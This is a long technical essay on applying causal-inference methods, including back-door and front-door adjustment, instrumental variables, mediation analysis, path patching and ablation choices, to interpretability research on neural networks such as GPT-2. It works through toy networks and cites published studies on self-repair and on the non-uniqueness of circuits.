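*Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) analyzes how identifiability changes when some variables are exact functions of their parents in the graph. The standard theory often assumes that every combination of variable values has positive probability, but exact functions can rule out some combinations. Back-door adjustment requires only that each value of the cause have positive probability within each group defined by the adjustment variables. Without any positivity requirement, the effect is not identifiable.

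They also give a simple rule for finding which variables a set determines when some variables are exact functions of others. The rule starts with the variables to adjust for and repeatedly adds any functional variable whose parents are all in the set, until there are no more to add. Starting from a network's whole input, it adds each layer in turn until the set contains every activation, including the supposed cause. Starting from H1 alone in the example with W, it stops immediately because one of H2's parents, W, is not in the set, so H2 can still vary.

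Exact functions can also help an analyst. In one of Chen and Darwiche's examples, a hidden variable B confounds X and Y, so the effect of X ordinarily cannot be recovered. If B is an exact function of a recorded variable A, the analyst can adjust for A instead, without knowing the function. In a network, the analyst can likewise adjust for earlier activations in place of a confounding activation that nobody recorded. X still has to vary among runs with the same A.

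Adjusting for only some activations can therefore work, as adjusting for H1 did, but the analyst has to choose the right ones. Suppose that the network also computes H3 = H1 + H2, which the output ignores. Substituting H1 = H3 − H2 into the output equation gives

Y = 2·(H3 − H2) + H2 = 2·H3 − H2

A regression of Y on H2 and H3 would fit perfectly but give an effect of −1 for H2, when the true effect is 1. H3 comes after H2 in the graph, so it does not belong in the adjustment set. Deciding what to adjust for in a hospital is usually a matter of judgement, but a researcher with the weights can read the answer from the architecture, or simply set H2 and measure the change in Y.

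Even when the graph is known, suitable variation is hard to find in a transformer. A component's activity is determined by the vectors it receives, so adjusting for all of them blocks the back-door paths but also fixes the component. Adjusting for a smaller set works only if the remaining variation reaches the output through that component alone, as W does. But the vector that enters a component also continues along the skip connection, where later components can read it. Some direction in the residual stream may affect only one component, but to establish this, a researcher would have to trace or test what all the later components do with it.

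### Front-door adjustment

The front-door formula needs a mediator that intercepts every directed path from the cause to the output. In the example with W, raising the cause X by 1 raises Y by 3, of which 2 comes through H1 and 1 through H2. With H2 as the mediator, the formula multiplies the effect of X on H2 (1) by the effect of H2 on Y among runs with the same X (also 1). It returns 1 instead of 3 because it leaves out the path through H1.

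Wu and Robeva (2026) prove in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* that this is the only condition that can't be relaxed. In some graphs, the formula stays correct even though confounding violates one or both of the other two conditions. But if any directed path from the cause to the outcome avoids the mediator, the formula is wrong for some data-generating process consistent with the graph. In their example, that path carries the entire effect, and the formula returns the same distribution of outcomes for every value of the cause, as if the cause had no effect.

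Skip connections create such bypasses around every attention head and every MLP. An analyst who chose one MLP as the mediator for the effect of a prompt would miss any effect that bypassed it. If later layers ignored that MLP entirely, the formula could at best return zero for the prompt's effect on the output.

A larger mediator solves this problem, but the formula then lacks the comparisons it needs. In the toy network, H1 and H2 together intercept both paths. In a transformer, the residual stream at every token position after a given layer intercepts every path, because the skip connections carry that stream. But the formula has to compare runs that have the same mediator value and different values of the cause, a requirement that *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) calls common support. Two runs with the same H1 have the same X, so no such pair exists in the toy network. In a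 transformer, two prompts could by coincidence produce the same vectors after some layer, but the formula needs every prompt to occur with every mediator value, and each prompt produces only one.

If the cause is an activation at one token position and the mediator is an attention head that also reads other positions, the mediator can vary while the cause stays the same, because the rest of the prompt varies. But the rest of the prompt usually affects the output by other routes too, so it confounds the mediator with the output. Adjusting for the cause does not block those paths. The analyst again needs variation like W, this time in the mediator.

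The front-door formula is unnecessary when the cause is the whole prompt. The formula adjusts for hidden common causes of the cause and the outcome. If the experimenter chose the prompt, the network's output depends only on that prompt and any random sampling, so P(y | do(prompt)) equals P(y | prompt). One run gives the probability of every possible next token.

The same holds for single inputs to a simple network if the experimenter sets them. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that predicts income from education, socioeconomic status and job role. In the world, status influences education, so the two are correlated in the data, and a regression of the model's predictions on status alone would mix their effects. An ordinary network has no arrow from one input to another, so changing the status input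 leaves the education input unchanged, and the resulting change in the prediction is the effect of the status input on the model. This effect may differ greatly from the effect of status on people's incomes. Reddy and colleagues therefore add connections between the inputs so that the network can also represent the effect of status through education.

### Instruments and direct patches

An instrument must move the activation and affect the output only by doing so. Researchers control the prompt completely, which makes prompt edits a tempting choice. In the toy network, however, using X as an instrument for H2 gives

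Cov(X, Y) / Cov(X, H2) = 3/1 = 3

This is wrong because X also reaches Y through H1. W gives the correct answer only because no other activation uses it.

The tokens of a prompt are much more like X than like W. Changing "Colosseum" to "Eiffel Tower" alters the residual stream at those positions from the bottom of the network up. All later components at those positions receive altered vectors, and attention heads can carry the difference to later positions. The edit therefore acts through many heads besides the one being studied, so the exclusion assumption fails. *OrthoFormer* (2026) uses earlier hidden states, rather than the prompt, as instruments for later ones, but earlier activations may also affect the output through other routes.

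In optogenetics, neuroscientists use light to trigger neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein, so the light is the counterpart of a prompt edit. In *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) simulated three neurons. Light stimulated A and B, but only B had a connection to C. A common method based on correlations between spikes wrongly indicated that A influenced C, because A and B fired together. The light is not a valid instrument for A, because it also affects C through B. An experimenter who doesn't know the wiring can't tell which of the two neurons carried the effect. Lepperød and colleagues instead use the refractory period, a short time after each spike in which a neuron can't fire again. Whether a neuron is in this state when the light comes on is close to random, so it can serve as an instrument for that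 neuron alone.

Anyone with a network's weights can make a perfect instrument by adding a random number V to H2 during the run. V shares no causes with any other variable, and it affects Y only through H2. But adding V is already an experiment on H2, and the instrumental formula only divides the resulting change in Y by the change in H2.

That division matters a great deal in a brain, where a pulse of light might raise the probability of a spike only from 0.2 to 0.3. The raw change in the second neuron's activity is then a tenth of the effect of a spike, and the division corrects for this. A patch that adds 1 to H2 raises it by 1 every time, so there is nothing to correct. Lepperød and colleagues describe stimulating the neuron directly as the gold standard, and say that regression would be enough if experimenters could fully control single neurons.

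### Can randomness or coarser records rescue the formulas?

Language models normally generate words by random sampling, training often involves random noise, and analysts rarely record activations in full detail. A defender of the formulas could therefore argue that networks are not deterministic in practice. Sometimes this is enough to make a formula valid.

Sampling adds randomness between forward passes, not within them. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks tokens other than the most probable one, but the text so far already fixes the activations that produced the probabilities. Among replies that are identical up to a given point, only chance determines the next token, so comparing how those replies continue gives an unbiased estimate of that token's effect. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains more generally that conditioning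 on the value of a noise variable with no parents is the same as setting it, because the variable acts as a randomised treatment.

Even so, setting the token is more efficient. A token with a probability of one in a thousand turns up about ten times in 10,000 samples, while an experimenter who inserts it gets it in every run. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens from sampling, so positivity fails for those tokens. Neither sampling nor setting a token isolates a single activation, because a new token changes activations throughout the following pass.

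Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero, usually only during training. Suppose the toy network has no W, but dropout sets H2 to zero in half of the runs. Among runs with the same H1, H2 is now sometimes X and sometimes 0, and Y differs by X between the two groups, so adjusting for H1 again gives an effect of 1.

The formula works here because each coin toss is an intervention. Running every input both with and without H2 would provide the same information and allow each input to be compared with itself. Dropout also limits H2 to two values, zero and its usual value. If dropout switches off other components at the same time, the result is H2's effect in a damaged network, which may be larger or smaller than its effect in the intact one.

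Coarser records are more treacherous, because they can produce an answer without making it correct. Suppose that the analyst records only whether H1 is positive or negative, and compares runs within each group. If v is the variance of X that remains within the groups, the estimate is

(3v + Var(W)) / (v + Var(W))

For a normally distributed X, v is 0.36 and the estimate with W in the network is 2.18, which is better than 2.6 but still far from 1. Recording H1 in narrower bands shrinks v and brings the estimate closer to 1. Without W, the formula reduces to 3v/v, which is 3 however narrow the bands are, because all the variation in H2 that the coarse record restored came from the confounder.

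*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes the corresponding trade-off for text, where a researcher wants to estimate the effect of one property and summarises everything else. A more detailed summary improves fidelity, because it leaves out less that could bias the result, but it reduces overlap, because fewer comparable texts differ in the property of interest.

A coarse record is harmless if it keeps everything about the confounder that affects the output. If the output were Y = 2·sign(H1) + H2, comparing runs with the same sign of H1 would give the correct slope of 1, even without W. The analyst would still be extrapolating, since positive values of H2 never occur with negative values of H1. Knowing that only the sign matters also requires examining how the network uses H1, and the obvious way to do that is to change H1 and see what happens.

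### Networks as test beds for estimators

Comparing a formula's estimate with an experimental result is useful for testing the formula. In a network, a researcher can hide some of the variables, apply the estimator to the rest, and then measure the effect directly. By contrast, it is hard to tell whether an estimate from hospital data is correct, because nobody knows the true effect.

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, used this approach to prepare for experiments on fruit flies. In a real fly, they can't independently stimulate and record every neuron at once, and unrecorded neurons may drive both neurons in a pair. They first simulated two unconnected neurons that shared a slowly drifting input. Regression estimated a connection between them no matter how much data they used. An instrumental estimate that used a randomly flickering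 laser as the instrument converged to the true connection strength of zero.

Pospisil and colleagues then simulated a whole fly brain of 121,327 neurons, taking the connection strengths from a map of the fly's wiring. The instrumental estimates were right on average but very noisy, mostly because they gave small non-zero strengths to the vast number of unconnected pairs of neurons. Using the wiring map as a starting guess cut the data needed at least tenfold, even when they deliberately made the map partly wrong. The simulation showed this more clearly than real flies could have, because nobody knows the true strengths in a fly.

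Language models can generate test data for less specialised problems. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho (2024) choose a causal graph and have a model fill in each variable by sampling from a list of phrases. The sampling provides the variation that a single forward pass lacks. They show the model only the text of that variable's parents, so that the data follow the graph. In one example, the model first picks the weather, then whether somebody goes to the gym or runs outside, and finally whether their marathon time improves. The weather is a confounder because it affects both the choice of exercise and the marathon result.

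To find the true effect, Bynum and Cho hold the weather and the background phrases fixed, replace "to the gym" with "for a run outside", and generate the outcome again. They can then give an estimator only the original records and compare its estimate with the true effect. With data from GPT-2, including the weather improved the estimate when the weather was a confounder, but not when they reversed the arrows to make it a collider. On a larger benchmark of thousands of datasets about breast cancer treatment, methods designed for causal questions did better than other methods, but even the best had trouble estimating effects for individuals.

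A good score shows that an estimator can handle the kind of confounding in the test, which may differ from the kind in a hospital or a fly. An estimator that ignores confounding should fail the test, so Bynum and Cho look for settings in which the raw comparison differs from the true effect. Recordings of a deterministic network also have to omit part of the input or include added noise. Otherwise the recorded input determines every activation, and even a perfect estimator has no cases with the same input but different activations to compare.

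## Choosing replacement values and separating paths

An experimenter can carry out an intervention perfectly and still measure the wrong effect. Besides choosing which activation to change, the experimenter has to choose its new value, the prompt on which the rest of the network runs, and the later components that receive the change. Mediation analysis is the part of causal theory that bears on these choices, because it divides the effect of a cause among the paths through which the cause acts.

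### Direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They explain it with Pearl's example of a drug whose side effect leads patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, the mediator.

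Write Y(1, 0) for the outcome when a patient takes the drug but uses as much aspirin as they would have used without it. The first number stands for the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for none) and the second for the treatment that sets the mediator. Then:

- total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- natural direct effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
- natural indirect effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

In a hospital, nobody can observe Y(1, 0). Once a patient has taken the drug, nobody can find out how much aspirin that patient would have used without it. Randomising the drug does not help, because each patient is still in only one arm of the trial. Researchers therefore assume that, among patients with the same recorded background, aspirin use under one treatment is unrelated to the outcome under the other. No trial can test this assumption directly, because it concerns one person under two treatments. *An Interventionist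 Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates mediation questions to avoid such "cross-world" quantities, so that future randomised trials can test the answers.

In a network, an experimenter can measure the missing quantity with one extra run. They save the mediator's value from a run on prompt 0 and insert it into a run on prompt 1.

Vig and colleagues used this to study gender stereotypes in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3% and "she" about 22%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it has when the prompt contains "man" instead.

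To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They edited this sentence by changing "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. For the ten heads with the largest indirect effects, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. Vig and colleagues found this surprising in a nonlinear model, and later work shows that the two effects often don't add up to the total.

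### Patching a clean run or a corrupted one

The amount by which the two effects fall short of the total is called the interaction:

INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that two common forms of activation patching differ by the same quantity. Let prompt 1 be a clean prompt, on which the model performs the task, and prompt 0 a corrupted version. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt and inserts the component's clean value, while noising runs the clean prompt and inserts the corrupted value.

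- denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = denoising effect + INT

The denoising effect is the natural indirect effect as Pearl and Vig define it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow another convention, under which the denoising effect is called the pure indirect effect and "natural" is reserved for the noising effect. Readers therefore need to check which experiment a paper reports.

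A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a component M and the rest of the network B each equal 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. The effect of M then depends on how the output combines them:

| Output | Denoising effect of M | Noising effect of M | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The larger of M and B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| M × B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

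If either M or B is enough to produce the output, noising M fails to detect its contribution because B still produces the output. Denoising M fails to detect it when the output needs both, because B is still corrupted.

Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The clean prompts mention one name twice, as in the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompts contain three different names. One name mover, a head that copies the right name to the output, has a denoising effect of 2.575 on the logit difference between the names. Its interaction is −2.281, so its noising effect is 0.294. A head that helps detect the repeated name has the opposite profile, with a denoising effect of 0.020 and a noising effect of 1.082. Its output is of little use in a corrupted run, where the other heads have found no repeated name.

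To see how much this matters for choosing important heads, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by each effect and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
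| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The correlation is high when the two prompts are nearly alike. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the interaction that explains this. The limit is the distance the edit moves the component, multiplied by the distance it moves the rest of the network and by the greatest curvature of the output in between. If the output is linear over that range, the interaction is zero however large the edit. Many of the artificial transformers on which researchers test their methods have almost no interaction for this reason. In 99 of 129 such transformers, it was below 0.00001 for every component and prompt pair, so a method could pass those tests and still fail on GPT-2.

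Making the prompts more alike can hide the effects of some heads. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition hardly change. Ranking heads by noising would then leave all four induction heads, which are one type of repetition-detecting head, out of the top 26. When the corrupted prompt has three new names instead, one of the induction heads ranks second.

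Interactions also affect groups of heads. Researchers have identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task, the set of components they consider responsible for the behaviour. Giving those 26 heads their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted, so a single importance score for them would hide the change of sign.

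### The recanting witness and path patching

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) showed in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that even unlimited experiments may not reveal how much of an effect passes along a particular path. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics doctors prescribe for it. A researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT.

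This requires two values of pneumonia at once. Survival has to respond to the pneumonia status the patient has with AZT, while the prescription has to respond to the status the patient would have had without it. An experiment that sets pneumonia can't do this, because it sends the same value down both paths. The literature calls such a variable a recanting witness.

Avin and colleagues give a general rule for graphs without hidden confounders. Experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if the cause influences some variable W along a path of interest, and W influences the outcome both along a path of interest and along one that the researcher wants to exclude. AZT also causes headaches, for which patients take painkillers. This path does not prevent identification because, in the example, headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the researcher can exclude the whole branch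 from the start.

Transformers are full of recanting witnesses, because a vector in the residual stream enters the next component and also bypasses it along the skip connection. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) use a two-layer network of this shape in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*:

A = x + f₀(x), Y = A + f₁(A)

Suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(A) = A², and the prompt changes x from 0 to 1, which raises Y from 0 to 12. If we keep x at 0 and set the output of f₀ to 2, then A is 2 and Y is 2 + 4 = 6. Of those 6 units, f₀ contributes 4 through f₁, and the other 2 bypass f₁.

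Path patching separates them by giving each reader its own copy of the value. The function f₁ receives 2 from f₀, while the final sum still receives 0, so Y is 4. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this for any set of paths by writing out the network's equation in full and giving each occurrence of the input its own label:

Y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Changing x₃ alone gives the 4 units, and this result equals Pearl's path-specific effect. Geiger and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure that uses two rounds of ordinary patching. The experimenter first computes what f₁ would output if it alone received the change, then inserts that output into the original run.

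*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) applies the method to prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible completion is above 32. To measure what the MLP in layer 10 contributes directly to the output, the paper replaces the MLP's value with the one from a prompt about 1701, but only on the connection to the logits. Layer 11 still receives the original value, which ordinary patching would have replaced too.

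Isolating a path does not remove its interactions with the rest of the network. In the small network, the path through f₀ and f₁ contributes 4 when everything else stays at x = 0, but 3² − 1² = 8 when everything else is at x = 1. The experimenter therefore still has to specify the background against which the path's effect is measured.

A network also has far too many paths to test individually. Each component with a skip connection doubles the number, so the 24 attention and MLP components of GPT-2 small give about 17 million paths, even without counting separate heads or token positions. Researchers instead test hypotheses about groups of paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied heads that continue a repeated phrase by copying the word that followed it last time. The simplest hypothesis is that these heads read the word to copy directly from the skip connection. When they fed unrelated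 text into all the other routes to that input, this hypothesis explained 64.1% of the heads' effect on prediction error. Adding routes through earlier heads at the same word to the hypothesis raised this to 86.2%, so the simplest version had omitted routes that the model uses.

### Zero, the average or a value from another prompt

Removing a component from a network, known as ablation, means replacing its value with another. The usual replacements are zero, the component's average over many prompts, and its value on another prompt (resampling). Suppose an activation A is 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the rest, and the output is Y = (A − 10)², so Y is always 1. Setting A to zero changes Y to 100, setting it to its average changes Y to 0, and resampling leaves Y at 1. Depending on the replacement, the activation seems to lower the output by 99, raise it by 1, or have no effect.

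All three results are correct, but they concern different changes to A. Resampling shows that Y does not depend on which prompt A comes from. Replacing A with its average removes all variation in A. Replacing it with zero also removes a constant that the later computation relies on, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to regard zero as neutral for a network.

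The choice of replacement value can decide a study's conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether circuits work better on the band of inputs from which researchers extracted them. With resampled values, they had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model with averages, and it vanished with zeros, so the apparent specialisation came from the resampled values. In models of 410 million parameters or more, setting the connections outside the circuit to zero cut accuracy to below 0.4%. When those connections were replaced with averages, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the models tested.

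Resampling is not always the better choice either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that patching between paired prompts misses any component that has the same value within each pair. For example, if both prompts ask for the city where a landmark stands, swapping activations between them will not reveal the component that represents "the answer is a city", but replacing that component with its average over more varied prompts would. The paper also reports the objection that averages can put the network into an unnatural state and remove variation it needs.

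Repeating the test with other replacement values is a sensible precaution. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for fixed sets of heads, comparing removal with patches in both directions. If the results differ, each holds only for the replacement that produced it.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Replacing only part of an activation vector can create an unnatural state, even when the new value comes from a real prompt. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc.

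They then tested three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a subspace that a training procedure has matched to some variable. They measured how far the altered activations would have to move for their distribution to match the natural one. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two natural samples.

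Whether that matters depends on what later layers do with the difference. If they ignore it, the output is the same as it would have been without it. In the harmful case, the change activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues construct an example in which a score above zero means class A. One of the units that feed the score computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

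The natural inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 for all four inputs. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first class-B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the unit to 0.5 and switches the network to class A. The switch comes entirely from a unit that plays no part in recognising natural members of class A, but an experimenter would conclude from it that this direction distinguishes the classes. In a longer version of the example, the same intervention looks harmless in one context and produces a third class in another.

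As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the subspace swap to keep altered activations close to natural ones that have the same values of the relevant variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this goal a small weight reduced the distance between altered and natural activations without lowering the method's accuracy. In an artificial task, the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned subspace worked better on classes left out of its training. They caution that hidden units may still become active even when the distance is smaller, and they have no general test for which differences are harmful.

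### When later layers compensate

Removing a component can also change what other components do. In the Hydra-effect experiments, later layers compensated for an overwritten one. McGrath and colleagues found this self-repair in a model trained without dropout, although researchers had suspected that it comes from dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts.

In mediation analysis, the total effect of removing a component includes the responses of later components. The direct effect is measured with later components held at their original values, so it includes only what the component itself adds to the output. Rushing and Nanda (2024) use the difference between the two effects to measure self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components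 have repaired the other 0.3.

In a test on a million tokens of ordinary text, removing individual heads from Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, led to self-repair for many of the heads. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Correcting every measured effect by a fixed percentage therefore won't work.

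Part of the repair, possibly 30%, happens without any backup component. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. For one head in a smaller model, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the stream shrank on 91% of tokens with resampled values, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros. The choice of replacement value therefore affects how much self-repair an experimenter sees.

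Other repair comes from components that are almost inactive until something fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the name-mover heads of GPT-2 small. Removing the three main ones changed the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

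A backup that does nothing in the intact model can look identical to a component that never matters. Gong and colleagues prove this for any score based on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. They instead remove each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect of removal grows. A randomly chosen known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. The method takes only a few runs per candidate, but someone has to identify the main heads first.

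The label "backup" may cover several kinds of head. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight backup heads had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Without the name movers, another head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and one head went from harming the task to helping it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues inserted values from corrupted prompts, whereas Gong and colleagues set the heads' contributions to zero, which may explain some of the difference.

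### Why the observational formulas do not help here

Confounding causes none of these problems, so a formula that removes it does not solve them. Ordinary recordings contain Y(0, 0) and Y(1, 1), in which a component and the rest of the network have processed the same prompt. The noising and denoising effects each require a mixed run. Back-door adjustment could use such a run only if it were already in the data. Recordings of an intact model also do not show what a dormant backup would do after a failure.

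The front-door formula uses a mediator to calculate the total effect of a cause, but it doesn't divide that effect among paths. Instrumental variables correct for incomplete uptake of a treatment, which doesn't occur with a patch.

Mediation theory is useful because it defines the estimand. The claim "this head contributes 0.3" is ambiguous unless we know whether the run was clean or corrupted, whether the head's output was replaced with zero or a resampled value, and whether later layers could respond or were held fixed. For the name mover with effects of 0.294 and 2.575, the choice of run alone changes the estimate almost ninefold.

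## Why full access does not make an explanation unique

Researchers often want to claim more than the size of an effect, such as that a group of heads is *the* circuit for a task, or that a direction in the residual stream represents honesty. Critics reply that such claims are not identifiable, a word that has three meanings in this literature.

| Question | What "identifiable" means | Does full access settle it? |
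|---|---|---|
| How large is an effect? | The data and assumptions allow only one value | Yes, for an activation: set it and rerun |
| Which circuit or algorithm produces a behaviour? | Only one candidate passes the chosen tests | No |
| Which features does a network contain? | A method recovers the true features, apart from their order and scale | No |

Back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment and instrumental variables address only the size of an effect, so evidence that a network has many equally good explanations doesn't justify using them. That evidence does call for care in drawing conclusions from experiments.

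### The demand for stated assumptions

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that interpretability needs causal identification. They ask researchers to state the estimand, the intervention class (the changes to the model that a claim covers) and the equivalence class (the explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart). Their main example is refusal. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If adding a vector to the activations produces more refusals, the vector affects refusals on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the vector is the refusal mechanism, or that it will still work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals).

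Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often claims were stronger than their evidence. A language model, with human oversight, graded each claim's method and wording on Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). In 53.5% of cases, the wording could be read as a stronger claim than the method supports. The figure falls to 47% if we accept claims that were too strong only because of a definite article or a conventional verb. A typical case is a patching experiment reported as finding "the circuit".

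These percentages depend heavily on how one reads a few words. When seven language models graded the same claims, the share they rated too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. The graders also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Their instructions were to treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, yet the same paper's checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Joshi and colleagues present the count as a measure of how easily readers could be misled, and say it is not evidence against the findings themselves.

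Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked instead for stated assumptions and found no dedicated section on them in any of 30 interpretability papers. But the two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show whether a paper had such a section. A smaller audit gives better evidence, because one coder searched the main text of ten papers that Lin and Liu had picked deliberately and also found no such section.

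The coders in the larger audit often disagreed. They agreed on whether a paper at least partly disclosed its assumptions for 57% of papers, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They also judged whether each paper treated a successful test, such as a large patching effect, as if it established the mechanism. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers did, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved.

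What would authors have to disclose? For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions:

- The circuit includes every pathway that contributes to the behaviour.
- The patch does not activate a pathway that is normally dormant.
- The output measure captures the behaviour of interest.

None of these is about confounding, and Lin and Liu say explicitly that they are not importing instrumental variables or any other particular causal framework. They want interpretability researchers to state their assumptions, as economists do, and to test at least one. A researcher can fully agree with this and still see no use for applying observational formulas to activations.

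Lin and Liu overstate the point, though, when they call such disclosure a logical requirement of any causal claim. If replacing a head's output lowers the logit difference by 0.3 on a given list of prompts, that is a measured causal effect whether or not the head belongs to a complete circuit. The assumptions become necessary when the researcher calls the head part of the mechanism.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

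A small network shows how rival explanations can survive even when every causal effect is known. It has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and it computes XOR: the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. It has four hidden units, each of which is 0 unless its condition holds:

- p = 1 if a is 1 and b is 0
- q = 1 if b is 1 and a is 0
- u = 1 if at least one input is 1
- v = 1 if both inputs are 1

The network outputs 1 when p + q + u − v is at least 1. If we delete u and v, the sum is p + q, and the remaining circuit computes XOR by checking for each of the two mixed cases. If we delete p and q instead, the sum is u − v, and the circuit computes XOR as "at least one, but not both". Both circuits are correct on every input and have two hidden units, so we cannot choose between them by accuracy or size. Of the 15 possible circuits with at least one hidden unit, six compute XOR perfectly.

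An experimenter who tries all the deletions learns this network's full causal structure. The network computes XOR in two ways, and either is enough. The ambiguity comes from testing only whether a circuit can reproduce the behaviour on its own. Calling p and q *the* mechanism implies that the network would fail without them, but a single experiment that deletes both shows that it still computes XOR.

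In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted competing explanations of trained networks. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR. They ran each of its possible sub-networks on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, they found 536 ways per circuit to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations.

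They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to four functions.

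The totals overstate the variety somewhat, because two circuits count as rivals even if they differ by only one connection. Nobody can repeat the exhaustive search in a language model, so the number of rivals there is unknown. Méloux and colleagues did examine a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Mappings that make any algorithm fit

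Researchers often use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, by comparing interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. In the indirect-object task, for example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

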